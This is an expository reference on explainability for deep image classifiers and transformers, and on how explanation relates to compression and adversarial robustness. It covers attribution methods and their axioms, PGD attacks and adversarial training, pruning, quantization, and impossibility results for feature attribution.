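# Explaining Deep Networks, and How Explanation Relates to Compression and Adversarial Robustness

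## Explanation, compression and robustness defined

A deep neural network is a chain of simple numerical operations, called layers, whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are learned from examples. These networks label photographs, read medical scans and write text. Research on explanation deals with the difficulty of understanding them, since nobody can look at millions of weights and tell why a network gave a particular answer. Research on compression deals with their size, since the weights may need more memory and computing time than a phone or a camera has. Research on adversarial robustness deals with their fragility, since a change to a picture too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Most of this work uses image classifiers, so the definitions below do too.

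### A classifier and its gradient

The input x is a list of N numbers. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, N is 150,528. The output is a list of C raw scores, called logits, one for each class, and S_c(x) is the score of class c. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The network predicts the class with the highest probability. The loss L(θ, x, y) is large when a network with weights θ gives the true label y a low probability. Training adjusts θ until the average loss over the training examples is small.

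*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) uses a geometric picture of the result throughout. A classifier divides the space of all possible inputs into regions, each with one label, and the surface where two regions meet is the decision boundary.

The gradient of the score of class c with respect to the input, ∂S_c/∂x, has one entry for each number in the input. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes as that number alone increases. Backpropagation, the procedure used in training to work out how to change the weights, also computes this gradient in a single backward pass through the network.

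The gradient is easiest to interpret in a linear model, S_c(x) = w·x + b, where it equals w for every input and a pixel with a large weight matters more than a pixel with a small one. A deep network is far from linear, so *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) approximates it as linear near a single image x₀. The first-order Taylor expansion gives S_c(x) ≈ w·x + b near x₀, where w is now the gradient at x₀. The saliency map is a picture of the gradient's absolute size at each pixel, using the largest of the three colour values. Because the approximation is only good close to x₀, the map describes how small changes to the image would affect the score.

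### Explaining one prediction, explaining the model

A saliency map is a local explanation because it concerns one image and one class. A global explanation describes how the model turns inputs into outputs in general. Simonyan and his co-authors produced both kinds. For the global one, they started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels to make S_c as high as possible, with a penalty on large pixel values. The result is a composite of what raises the score for a class such as "goose", and is not tied to any particular photograph. A saliency map that highlights a dog's ears in one picture is only weak evidence that the network recognises dogs by their ears, but people often generalise from local explanations in this way.

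The other distinction is between models that are readable as built, such as a short decision tree or a linear model with few inputs, and models that need a separate explanation. For most deep networks the explanation is post hoc, meaning that someone applies a separate method to the network after training. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), whose tutorial covers post hoc methods for image classifiers, points out that these methods add their own limitations to those of the model. A post hoc explanation can be wrong about the network, so it needs to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network uses to reach its output. It also needs to be stable, meaning that it stays much the same when the input changes slightly and the prediction does not change. For a readable model, the concerns are whether it is small enough for a person to read and how much accuracy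 it gives up to be readable.

Some authors use "interpretability" for a property of the model and "explainability" for the procedures people apply to it. Nielsen and colleagues make this distinction but acknowledge that the literature uses the words interchangeably. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) offers a finer classification, sorting methods by intent, object, presentation and methodology.

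### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took correctly classified images and searched for the smallest change that would make the network output a chosen wrong label. They always found one, and it was hard to see. Random noise does much less damage. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise more than fifteen times as large left it at 51%. Some of the examples also fooled other networks, including ones trained on different data, so the flaw is not specific to one training run.

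Two norms are commonly used to measure whether a change is small. The max norm (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single input number. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 may change every colour value by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a big change to one pixel or a tiny change to all of them. In a 32-by-32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, far over the 0.5 limit. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 limit but exceeds the ℓ∞ one. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that training against one norm may do little against another, so a claim of robustness should specify both the norm and the budget ε.

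*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that such small changes work because deep networks behave too linearly, whereas early speculation had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εmn. No input changes by more than ε, but the effect grows with n, and images have very many inputs. The paper argued that deep networks are linear enough near a typical image for the same method to work. The resulting one-step attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only its signs, and adds ε times those signs to the image. At ε = 0.25, it drove a simple linear classifier of MNIST digits to an error rate of 99.9%.

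Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats that step with a smaller stride α:

```
x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign( ∇x L(θ, x(t), y) ) )
```

The projection Π moves any step that leaves the permitted region around the original image back to the nearest permitted point. For the max norm, this means clipping each value to its permitted range. Although PGD stands for projected gradient descent, the attack increases the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Accuracy under PGD is still only an upper estimate of true robustness, because another attack may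 succeed where PGD fails.

### Adversarial training and its price

The defence that Mądry and colleagues proposed writes the attacker into the training objective:

```
minimise over θ:   average over (x, y) of   [ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of  L(θ, x + r, y) ]
```

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change r within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images instead of the clean ones. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images with the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The attack has to be strong. When the same team trained with the one-step attack at a large ε, the networks adapted to the narrow set of changes that attack produces and had no resistance to PGD.

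Each PGD step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, so training with a seven-step attack takes roughly eight times as much computation. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues put the increase at up to fifty times in some cases.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unattacked images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the wide network that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% with ordinary training. Their adversarially trained network reached 87.3%, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. The loss of about eight points on unattacked images is typical. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from a public leaderboard with accuracies that other authors had published for ordinarily trained models. The table gives the mean results, and its fourth column shows accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

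| Dataset and budget | Models | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Gap to an ordinary model of the same or a related architecture | Gap, same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points | −14.0 points |
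| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points | −8.5 points |

About half of the matches are substitutes, used because nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact architecture, so the last column is more reliable. The leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024. Its most robust CIFAR-10 model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% under attack, so the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness has shrunk since 2017 but not disappeared.

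Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, showed that making a classifier robust can reduce its accuracy even with unlimited data. They constructed a task with two labels, in which one input feature, whose value is 1 or −1, agrees with the label 95% of the time. Ten thousand others (say) are almost pure noise, shifted on average by only 0.03 towards the right label. Each of these is nearly useless alone, but their average gives the right answer more than 99% of the time, so ordinary training relies on them. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift all ten thousand towards the wrong label, which makes their average almost always wrong but barely changes the strong feature. A robust classifier therefore has to rely on the strong feature, which limits its accuracy to 95%. They also proved that any classifier for this task that errs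 on a fraction e of clean inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19e, so one with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% under attack.

The theorem does not establish whether photographs resemble this invented task. "Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" also reports that a linear classifier of MNIST digits puts weight on many barely informative pixels, and that adversarial training removes those weights. With few training examples, adversarial training can raise clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, but it lowers accuracy as the training set grows. Goodfellow and colleagues had already seen adversarial training improve clean accuracy in 2014, when error on MNIST fell from 0.94% to 0.84%.

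### Making a network smaller or cheaper

Compression covers several techniques, and what they save differs more than the common name suggests.

Magnitude pruning sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, usually with some further training so that the remaining weights can compensate. This saves storage, because a file only has to list the non-zero weights and their positions, but it often doesn't make the network faster, because ordinary chips take as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, filters or attention heads. This leaves a smaller dense network, which does run faster on ordinary hardware. But because structured pruning removes weights in whole groups, it tends to lose more accuracy than magnitude pruning for the same number of weights.

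Quantization stores weights, and often the intermediate values (activations), with fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts memory to a quarter and speeds up arithmetic on chips that support low precision. An engineer can quantize a finished network, which takes little compute but can lose accuracy. The engineer can also retrain the network fully with the rounding built in, which keeps accuracy near the original, according to *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026).

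Low-rank approximation replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two thin ones. For example, a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix holds a million numbers, while a 1,000-by-50 matrix and a 50-by-1,000 matrix together hold 100,000. The number of multiplications falls in the same proportion. Distillation trains a separate, smaller network, the student, to reproduce the large network's output probabilities. The saving depends on the student's size, and the method requires another training run. Because the student is a new network, it may reach the same outputs in a different way.

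Networks usually have parameters that can be removed. *Systematic Characterization of Minimal Deep Learning Architectures* (2026) reports that up to 60% of parameters in image classifiers are redundant, and that quantization does more harm to networks that had fewer parameters to begin with. *ARMOR* (2026) pruned and quantized AlexNet, an older image network, to recognise targets in radar images on a reprogrammable chip. The time per image, measured on the chip, fell to 10% of the baseline, while robustness fell by only 0.25%. This result covers one network on one dataset, and the pruning method took the chip's resource use into account from the start.

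### How the three subjects met

Explanation and robustness were studied together from the beginning, as the 2013 paper that named adversarial examples opens with a finding about explanation. Researchers had been interpreting single units inside a network by collecting the images that activated them most. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random combinations of units and got collections that looked just as meaningful, which casts doubt on assigning a meaning to any single unit.

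Saliency maps and adversarial attacks also overlap mathematically, because both use gradients with respect to the input. A saliency map shows the sizes of the entries in the gradient of a class score, while the one-step attack uses only the signs of the entries in the gradient of the loss. Training that changes how a network responds to attacks would therefore probably change its saliency maps. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that adversarial training made their network's weights more localized and easier to interpret, and Tsipras and colleagues later reported that it produced input gradients that line up better with what people see in the image. In 2020, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues still treated the greater clarity of robust networks as an unconfirmed hypothesis.

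Compression entered this research partly for practical reasons, since a network in a car or a hospital device may have to use few computing resources, be hard to fool and be open to inspection. The technical reason is that compression reduces a network's capacity, and Mądry and colleagues found that robustness needs capacity. A small network that could learn MNIST well by ordinary training gave every image the same label after adversarial training.

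*Explainable deep learning for efficient and robust pattern recognition* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2021) surveys all three topics in turn. It is a guest editorial for a special issue of *Pattern Recognition* and introduces thirty papers in three groups: explanation methods, compression and acceleration, and robustness together with stability in training. Work on the links between the groups has been patchier. For example, *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) studies how pruning affects interpretability but leaves adversarial robustness for future work.

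Taking the subjects in pairs gives the questions for the rest of this reference:

- Does training a network to resist attacks improve its explanations, and does training it for better explanations make it harder to attack?
- Does a compressed network still reach its outputs for the same reasons as the original, and can explanations show which parts are safe to remove?
- Does compression make a network easier to attack, or harder?

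## Attribution methods and how they score input features

An attribution method takes a trained network, an input and a class, and returns one score per input feature. The saliency map is the simplest case. Different methods answer different questions, so two of them can disagree about the same prediction without either being wrong. A function small enough to work out by hand makes the differences visible:

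```
f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)
```

The example network here uses ReLU(z), the most common nonlinear step in deep networks, which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network's output f rises with x1 + x2 until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. It is 0 at (0,0) and 1 at (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), so either feature is enough on its own. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used a network of this form to show where older methods go wrong. Each method has to explain the output at (1,1), and methods that need a point of comparison, called a baseline, use (0,0).

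### Methods built on the gradient

The plain gradient scores feature i by ∂S_c/∂x_i, which measures how much a tiny change to that feature would alter the output. At (1,1) the function is flat, so both features correctly score 0 by this measure. But these scores are little help in identifying which features brought the output up to 1. This problem is known as saturation.

Gradient times input scores feature i by x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i. In a linear model, this product is exactly what the feature adds to the score. In a deep network, it estimates what the feature adds, assuming the slope is constant from zero to the feature's current value. Since the slope at (1,1) is 0, both features score 0 again.

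SmoothGrad deals with a different weakness. Saliency maps of photographs look speckled, because the gradient can vary a lot between nearly identical images. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image n times and averages the gradients:

```
A_i = (1/n) · Σ_k  ∂S_c/∂x_i  at  x + noise_k,     noise_k ~ Normal(0, σ²)
```

Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input measures how the score responds around that input. In the example, a noisy copy has a non-zero gradient only if the noise pulls the sum below 1. With σ = 0.5 this happens to about 8% of copies, so each feature's average gradient is about 0.08. With σ = 0.1 both averages are practically zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the function. Averaging the gradients' absolute values instead loses this property.

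Two early variants, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, produce cleaner pictures by changing the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation stops the signal at any ReLU whose input was negative when the network processed the image. Deconvolutional networks instead stop the signal wherever the signal itself is negative, and guided backpropagation stops it in both cases. Discarding negative signals hides features that count against a class. A worse problem is that both variants recover the input image and do not reflect how the network decides, according to a proof by Nie and colleagues cited in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025).

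Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, gets round saturation by also using gradients from outside the flat region. With x′ as the baseline, the score is:

```
IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹  ∂S_c/∂x_i  at  x′ + α(x − x′)   dα
```

In practice, one computes the gradient at evenly spaced points on the straight line from baseline to input, then multiplies each feature's average gradient by that feature's total change. In the example, the points are (α, α). The gradient for each feature is 1 while α is below one half and 0 afterwards, so it averages one half, and each feature scores 1/2. Each score measures how much of the change in output the feature accounts for as the input moves along the line. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′) because, by the chain rule, the output's rate of change along the line is the sum,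 over the features, of each gradient times that feature's total change.

Sundararajan and colleagues also used the method to find a mistake in a network that predicted the activity of molecules. Several atoms received identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. The researchers then found that the architecture did not fully combine the atom features with the features of atom pairs.

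### Methods that pass scores back layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share again, down to the input. In the version called the ε-rule, neuron j receives:

```
R_j = Σ_k  [ a_j·θ_jk / (ε + Σ_i a_i·θ_ik) ] · R_k
```

where a_j is the neuron's activation, θ_jk the weight connecting it to neuron k above, and R_k the relevance that k holds. If two inputs contributed 4 and 2 to a neuron that holds relevance 3, they get about 2 and 1. The small constant ε prevents division by numbers near zero. As Nielsen and colleagues explain, it also absorbs some relevance where contributions are weak or cancel.

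LRP thus traces the output back, layer by layer, to the neurons whose activation produced it. For ReLU networks without constant terms, the ε-rule reduces to gradient times input. In the example, it also gives both features a score of 0 at (1,1). The output there is the constant 1 minus a ReLU whose value is 0, so no relevance passes through the ReLU. LRP users often apply different rules at different layers, and Sarpong and Commey report that this gives more faithful maps than any single rule.

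DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, compares the network's activations on the input with those on the baseline. Its Rescale rule gives each nonlinear step a multiplier, the change in the step's output divided by the change in its input. For a linear step, the multiplier is the weight. Multipliers combine along the network as derivatives do in the chain rule. Between (0,0) and (1,1), the input of the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is 1/2. The weights before and after it are both −1, and their product is 1. Each feature changed by 1, so each scores 1/2. Like Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT estimates how much of the difference from the baseline output each feature accounts for, but it takes one large step per neuron, while Integrated Gradients takes many small steps through the whole function.

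### Class activation maps

Convolutional image networks keep a spatial layout until their late layers. The last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps A^k, each a small grid that shows where some learned pattern occurs. Class activation mapping (CAM) applies to networks that average each map to a single number and pass the averages to one linear layer. The class score is then a weighted sum of the maps, averaged over positions, plus a constant. CAM shows the weighted sum at each position, before averaging.

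Grad-CAM extends the idea to other convolutional networks by computing the weights from gradients:

```
α_k = average over positions (i,j) of  ∂S_c/∂A^k(i,j)
map(i,j) = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · A^k(i,j) )
```

The map shows which regions contain patterns that raise the class score. It is coarse because the software has to stretch a small grid, often 7 by 7 for a 224 by 224 image, to the size of the image. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) attributes the poor resolution to this stretching. Averaging the gradient over positions also loses information. If a pattern supports the class in one corner and counts against it in another, α_k averages the two effects. HiResCAM, a later variant, avoids this by multiplying each activation by its own gradient.

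### Methods that change the input

These methods only need the network's outputs, so they also work on a model whose weights are secret.

Occlusion replaces one part of the input with a neutral value, leaves the rest unchanged, and records how much the model's output drops. For photographs, the part is usually a square patch that slides across the image. In the example, removing either feature leaves the output at 1, so both features score 0. Removing both would lower the output by 1, but this drop is missed when features are removed one at a time. The same problem could arise in a photograph if a classifier needed only one of a car's two visible wheels.

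Mask-learning methods instead search for the region whose removal lowers the score most, with a penalty on the region's size. With a small enough penalty, the search would pick both features in the example.

LIME approximates the network in the neighbourhood of an input with a linear model, whose coefficients are the scores. It masks random subsets of the features, records the output each time, and fits the model with more weight on masked inputs that are closer to the original. The example has four possible masks. If all four have equal weight, both coefficients are 1/2. If (0,0) has very little weight, the fit mostly covers points where the output is 1, and both coefficients fall towards 0. The size of the neighbourhood, which the weighting sets, therefore partly determines whether LIME detects saturation.

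RISE also uses random masks but does no fitting. A pixel's score is the average output over the masks that leave it visible. In the example, the output is 1 whenever either feature is visible, so both features score 1. A pixel with no influence would still receive the average output, so only differences between pixels' scores are informative.

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. Start from the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time in random order, and credit each feature with the change in output when its turn comes. The Shapley value is the average credit over all orders:

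```
φ_i = Σ_S  [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
```

Here d is the number of features, S runs over the sets of features that exclude i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S have their actual values. In the example, whichever feature comes first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages 1/2 over the two orders.

SHAP is the common name for Shapley values applied to model predictions. Its general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, is LIME's regression with a particular weighting. A mask that leaves s of the d features visible gets weight (d − 1) / [C(d,s) · s · (d − s)], where C(d,s) is the number of ways to choose s features from d. The intercept must equal the output at the baseline, and the scores must add up to the total change in output from that baseline. The regression returns the exact Shapley values when it includes every possible mask.

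Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree in the example but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on the function min(x1, x2) at the input (1,3), with baseline (0,0). Integrated Gradients gives x1 all the credit because x1 is the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally because the output stays at 0 until both features have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues disagree because they think both inputs matter to a minimum. They added a second rule to DeepLIFT partly because its Rescale rule also gives all the credit to the smaller input.

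### The axioms

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a photograph. Researchers can delete the high-scoring pixels and measure how the network's output changes, but they can't always tell whether a poor result comes from a bad attribution or from the network responding oddly to a damaged image. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore looked for properties that any attribution method should have.

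- **Completeness:** the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. A second part requires a score of zero for any feature that the function ignores.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however differently they are built.

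The table compares the methods on the first part of sensitivity and on the other two axioms. It omits CAM and Grad-CAM because they score positions in an internal layer rather than input features.

| Method | Scores for x1, x2 in the example | Completeness | Sensitivity, first part | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 0 | No | No | Yes |
| Gradient times input | 0, 0 | Only for linear models | No | Yes |
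| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | 0.08, 0.08 | No | No | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/2, 1/2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LRP, ε-rule | 0, 0 | Not in general | Not in general | No |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1/2, 1/2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Occlusion | 0, 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| LIME | 1/2, 1/2 with equal weights | No | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| RISE | 1, 1 | No | No | Yes |
| Shapley values | 1/2, 1/2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

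Occlusion satisfies the sensitivity axiom even though it scores both features in the example zero. The axiom applies only when the input differs from the baseline in exactly one feature, and here it differs in two. Occlusion does violate completeness, because its scores add up to 0 while the output rose by 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and LRP fail implementation invariance with a pair of small networks:

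```
first network:   ReLU( ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2) )
second network:  ReLU( ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2) )
```

The two functions are identical. At (3,1) with baseline (0,0), DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 on the first network but 2 and −1 on the second. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 on both. The chain rule holds for derivatives but not, in general, for the ratios of finite differences that DeepLIFT uses, so DeepLIFT's scores depend on how the network divides the computation into intermediate steps. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the finding. Sarpong and Commey list both methods as invariant under their standard rules, which the counterexample contradicts.

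Invariance matters when the goal is to explain how a function behaves, because identical functions should then get the same attributions. Different attributions might be acceptable to someone studying what happens inside one particular network.

The axioms rule out some methods but leave more than one. Adding linearity (the attributions of a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions) leaves only methods that integrate gradients along one or more paths from baseline to input. Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable features alike, but Shapley values, which average over many paths along the edges of the box between baseline and input, meet the same axioms. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* reports that Lundstrom and colleagues qualified the original claims in 2022.

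### The baseline problem

Every complete method explains the difference between the output at the input and the output at a baseline, so its scores depend on which baseline the user chooses. If the baseline in the example were (1,0) instead of (0,0), the output would be 1 at both the baseline and the input, and Integrated Gradients and Shapley values would both give zero to both features. For the product x1·x2 at (1,1), Sarpong and Commey show that Integrated Gradients gives 1/2 to each feature with baseline (0,0), but 0 to x1 and 1 to x2 with baseline (1,0).

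For images, the usual baseline is all black. A black pixel in the photograph, such as one in a black cat's fur, then equals its baseline value, so the factor x_i − x′_i is zero and the pixel scores zero however much the network relies on it. Using an average image as the baseline avoids this for black pixels but creates the same problem for grey ones. Other options are to use a blurred copy of the photograph, or to average the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data, which takes more computation.

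Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a baseline that contains no signal, as well as having a low class score. They point out that an adversarial example can score near zero for a class while looking like an ordinary photograph. If used as the baseline, its artefacts would appear in the attributions. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results from a baseline of the typical frequencies of the four letters, and also from averaging over shuffled copies of the sequence. Gradient times input implicitly uses a baseline of zero.

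Shapley values have a related difficulty when features are correlated. Suppose a model outputs x1 and ignores x2, but in the data x1 and x2 are always equal, with an average of 0. At (1,1), replacing missing features with zeros gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0. If v(S) is instead defined as the average output among data points that match the known features, knowing x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1, so both features score 1/2 even though the model never uses x2. Replacing features with zeros describes the model but evaluates it on combinations such as (1,0) that never occur. Averaging over matching data points avoids this problem, but the scores then mix the model's behaviour with correlations in the data. Researchers have recommended both methods, so a published Shapley value is hard to interpret unless the method is stated.

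### What an attribution cannot tell

People often read a positive score as a sign that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero as a sign that the feature does not matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which PNAS published in 2024, proved that complete methods do not support these readings in general. Their theorem is about a user who sees the scores at x and wants to know how the output behaves when feature j moves by at most δ. It has three premises:

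- The method is complete and linear. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, the score of feature j depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP qualify.
- The feature varies continuously, and the baseline includes values more than δ away from x_j.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near x_j with a piecewise linear function further out. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

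The theorem applies to any rule that uses only the scores to decide which of two behaviours a model has, such as rising or falling. It states that the rule's worst-case chance of being right for rising models and its worst-case chance for falling models add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss already achieves.

For a single feature, the proof takes x = 1 and a baseline of 0. It compares two functions that both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at x, but one is rising at x and the other is falling. Completeness requires a score of 1 for both, so the score cannot tell them apart. The same construction works for any two behaviours, because the function's values far from x can be set to produce any desired score. With more features, the proof uses models that depend on feature j alone, and linearity reduces the problem to the one-feature case.

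The worst case over all permitted models might be rare among trained networks, so the paper also examines average cases. For the simple functions ax^n − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the sign of any complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well attributions showed whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method did well on the three image datasets. The image tests scored single pixels, ten per image, so they provide little evidence about scores summed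 over whole regions.

Despite the theorem, a complete attribution still divides up the change from the baseline correctly, according to its own rule. The plain gradient, which is not complete, reliably detects whether the output responds to a small enough change, and all the common methods recover a linear model. One can also test a feature's effect directly by changing the feature and running the network. For ten features and a model whose output never changes faster than its input, the paper calculates that about 20,000 evaluations detect over 90% of the cases where a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method does not scale to whole images.

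The theorem concerns only what users can infer from attribution methods that are complete and linear. Sarpong and Commey describe it more broadly, as proof that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does claim that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when a model is trained on collinear features, meaning features that carry nearly the same information.

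### The cost of one explanation

The table gives the number of forward and backward passes for one explanation of one class. The sample sizes for SmoothGrad, LIME and KernelSHAP are those used by Bilodeau and colleagues, who applied LIME and KernelSHAP to small tabular datasets.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input, LRP, Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | 2, one of them for the baseline | 1 |
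| SmoothGrad, 100 noisy copies | 100 | 100 |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 | 20 to 300 |
| LIME, 100 samples | 100 | 0 |
| Occlusion, 224-by-224 image, separate 16-by-16 patches | 197 | 0 |
| RISE | Typically thousands | 0 |
| KernelSHAP, 500 masks and 100 baselines | Up to 50,000 | 0 |
| Exact Shapley values, 20 features, one baseline | 1,048,576 | 0 |

The range of steps for Integrated Gradients comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who found that step counts in this range usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of its correct value. A translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps. Because of completeness, a user can check the result by adding up the scores, and take more steps if the total is off.

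Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. Sampling random orders helps, but a single order for an image of 100 by 100 pixels still takes about 10,000 forward passes if each pixel is a feature. Software for images therefore masks and scores groups of pixels. The masked inputs don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can handle many at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

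Trained explainers shift much of the computation to an earlier training stage. Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network to predict the mask that a mask-learning method would otherwise search for, so explaining a new image takes only a pass through that network. FastSHAP, by Jethani and colleagues, does the same for Shapley values. Its explainer network takes an input and outputs a score for every feature, and is trained to minimise KernelSHAP's regression error averaged over many inputs and masks. Training doesn't require exact Shapley values, which would take too much computation to obtain for a whole training set. Training an explainer is worthwhile when there are many inputs to explain. The drawback is that the second network makes errors of its own, and it may be least accurate on unusual inputs, where people are most likely to want an explanation.

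### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind language models and many recent image classifiers, divide the input into tokens (pieces of words or patches of an image) and represent each token as a list of numbers. An attribution method scores each number in the list, and the token's score is the sum of those scores. Sundararajan and colleagues did this with an earlier type of translation network, and the English input word "and" received most of the score for the German output word "und".

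A transformer's attention weights are easy to display but unreliable as attributions. Each attention layer computes these weights for every token, and they determine how much information the token takes from each of the others. Sarpong and Commey cite work showing that quite different attention weights can lead to nearly the same prediction. The weights also don't capture every route information takes, since each layer adds its result to the token's previous numbers and then processes every token separately.

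Attention rollout averages each layer's attention matrix A with the identity matrix I, which represents the information a token keeps, and multiplies the results, (A + I)/2, across all layers. The product estimates how much of each input token reaches each final position. Rollout doesn't use the class score, so an image of a cat and a dog gets the same map for "cat" as for "dog". Transformer relevance propagation, an extension of LRP, starts from the class score and passes it back through the attention layers and the rest of the network. Sarpong and Commey, whose literature search ended in April 2025, treat these two as the standard methods for transformers.

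Gradient times input works poorly with attention because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. For the product x1·x2 at (1,1), gradient times input gives 1 to each factor, a total of 2 for an output of 1. Integrated Gradients with baseline (0,0) gives 1/2 to each. LRP needs special rules to keep the total constant through such products. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients agree closely in simple networks, but Sarpong and Commey report that they do not in transformers.

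Deng and colleagues list language models, vision transformers and image generators among the systems that researchers now study with attributions. Text adds two difficulties. First, the all-zero baseline and the points between it and a real sentence don't correspond to any text, so Integrated Gradients evaluates the model on inputs that never appeared in training. Second, a language model makes a separate prediction for every token it writes, so explaining a 200-token answer with 50 steps of Integrated Gradients per token takes 10,000 forward and 10,000 backward passes.

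## Explanations in terms of concepts and internal features

An attribution map can show which part of a photograph raised a class score, but not which property of that part did so. If the map is bright over a dog's head, the network may be responding to the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur or its colour. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem as knowing "where" but not "what". In its example, a standard image classifier labelled a picture of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". A heat map doesn't explain the mistake, but the paper's method linked it to dirt and ski pants, which often appear in photographs of people with shovels.

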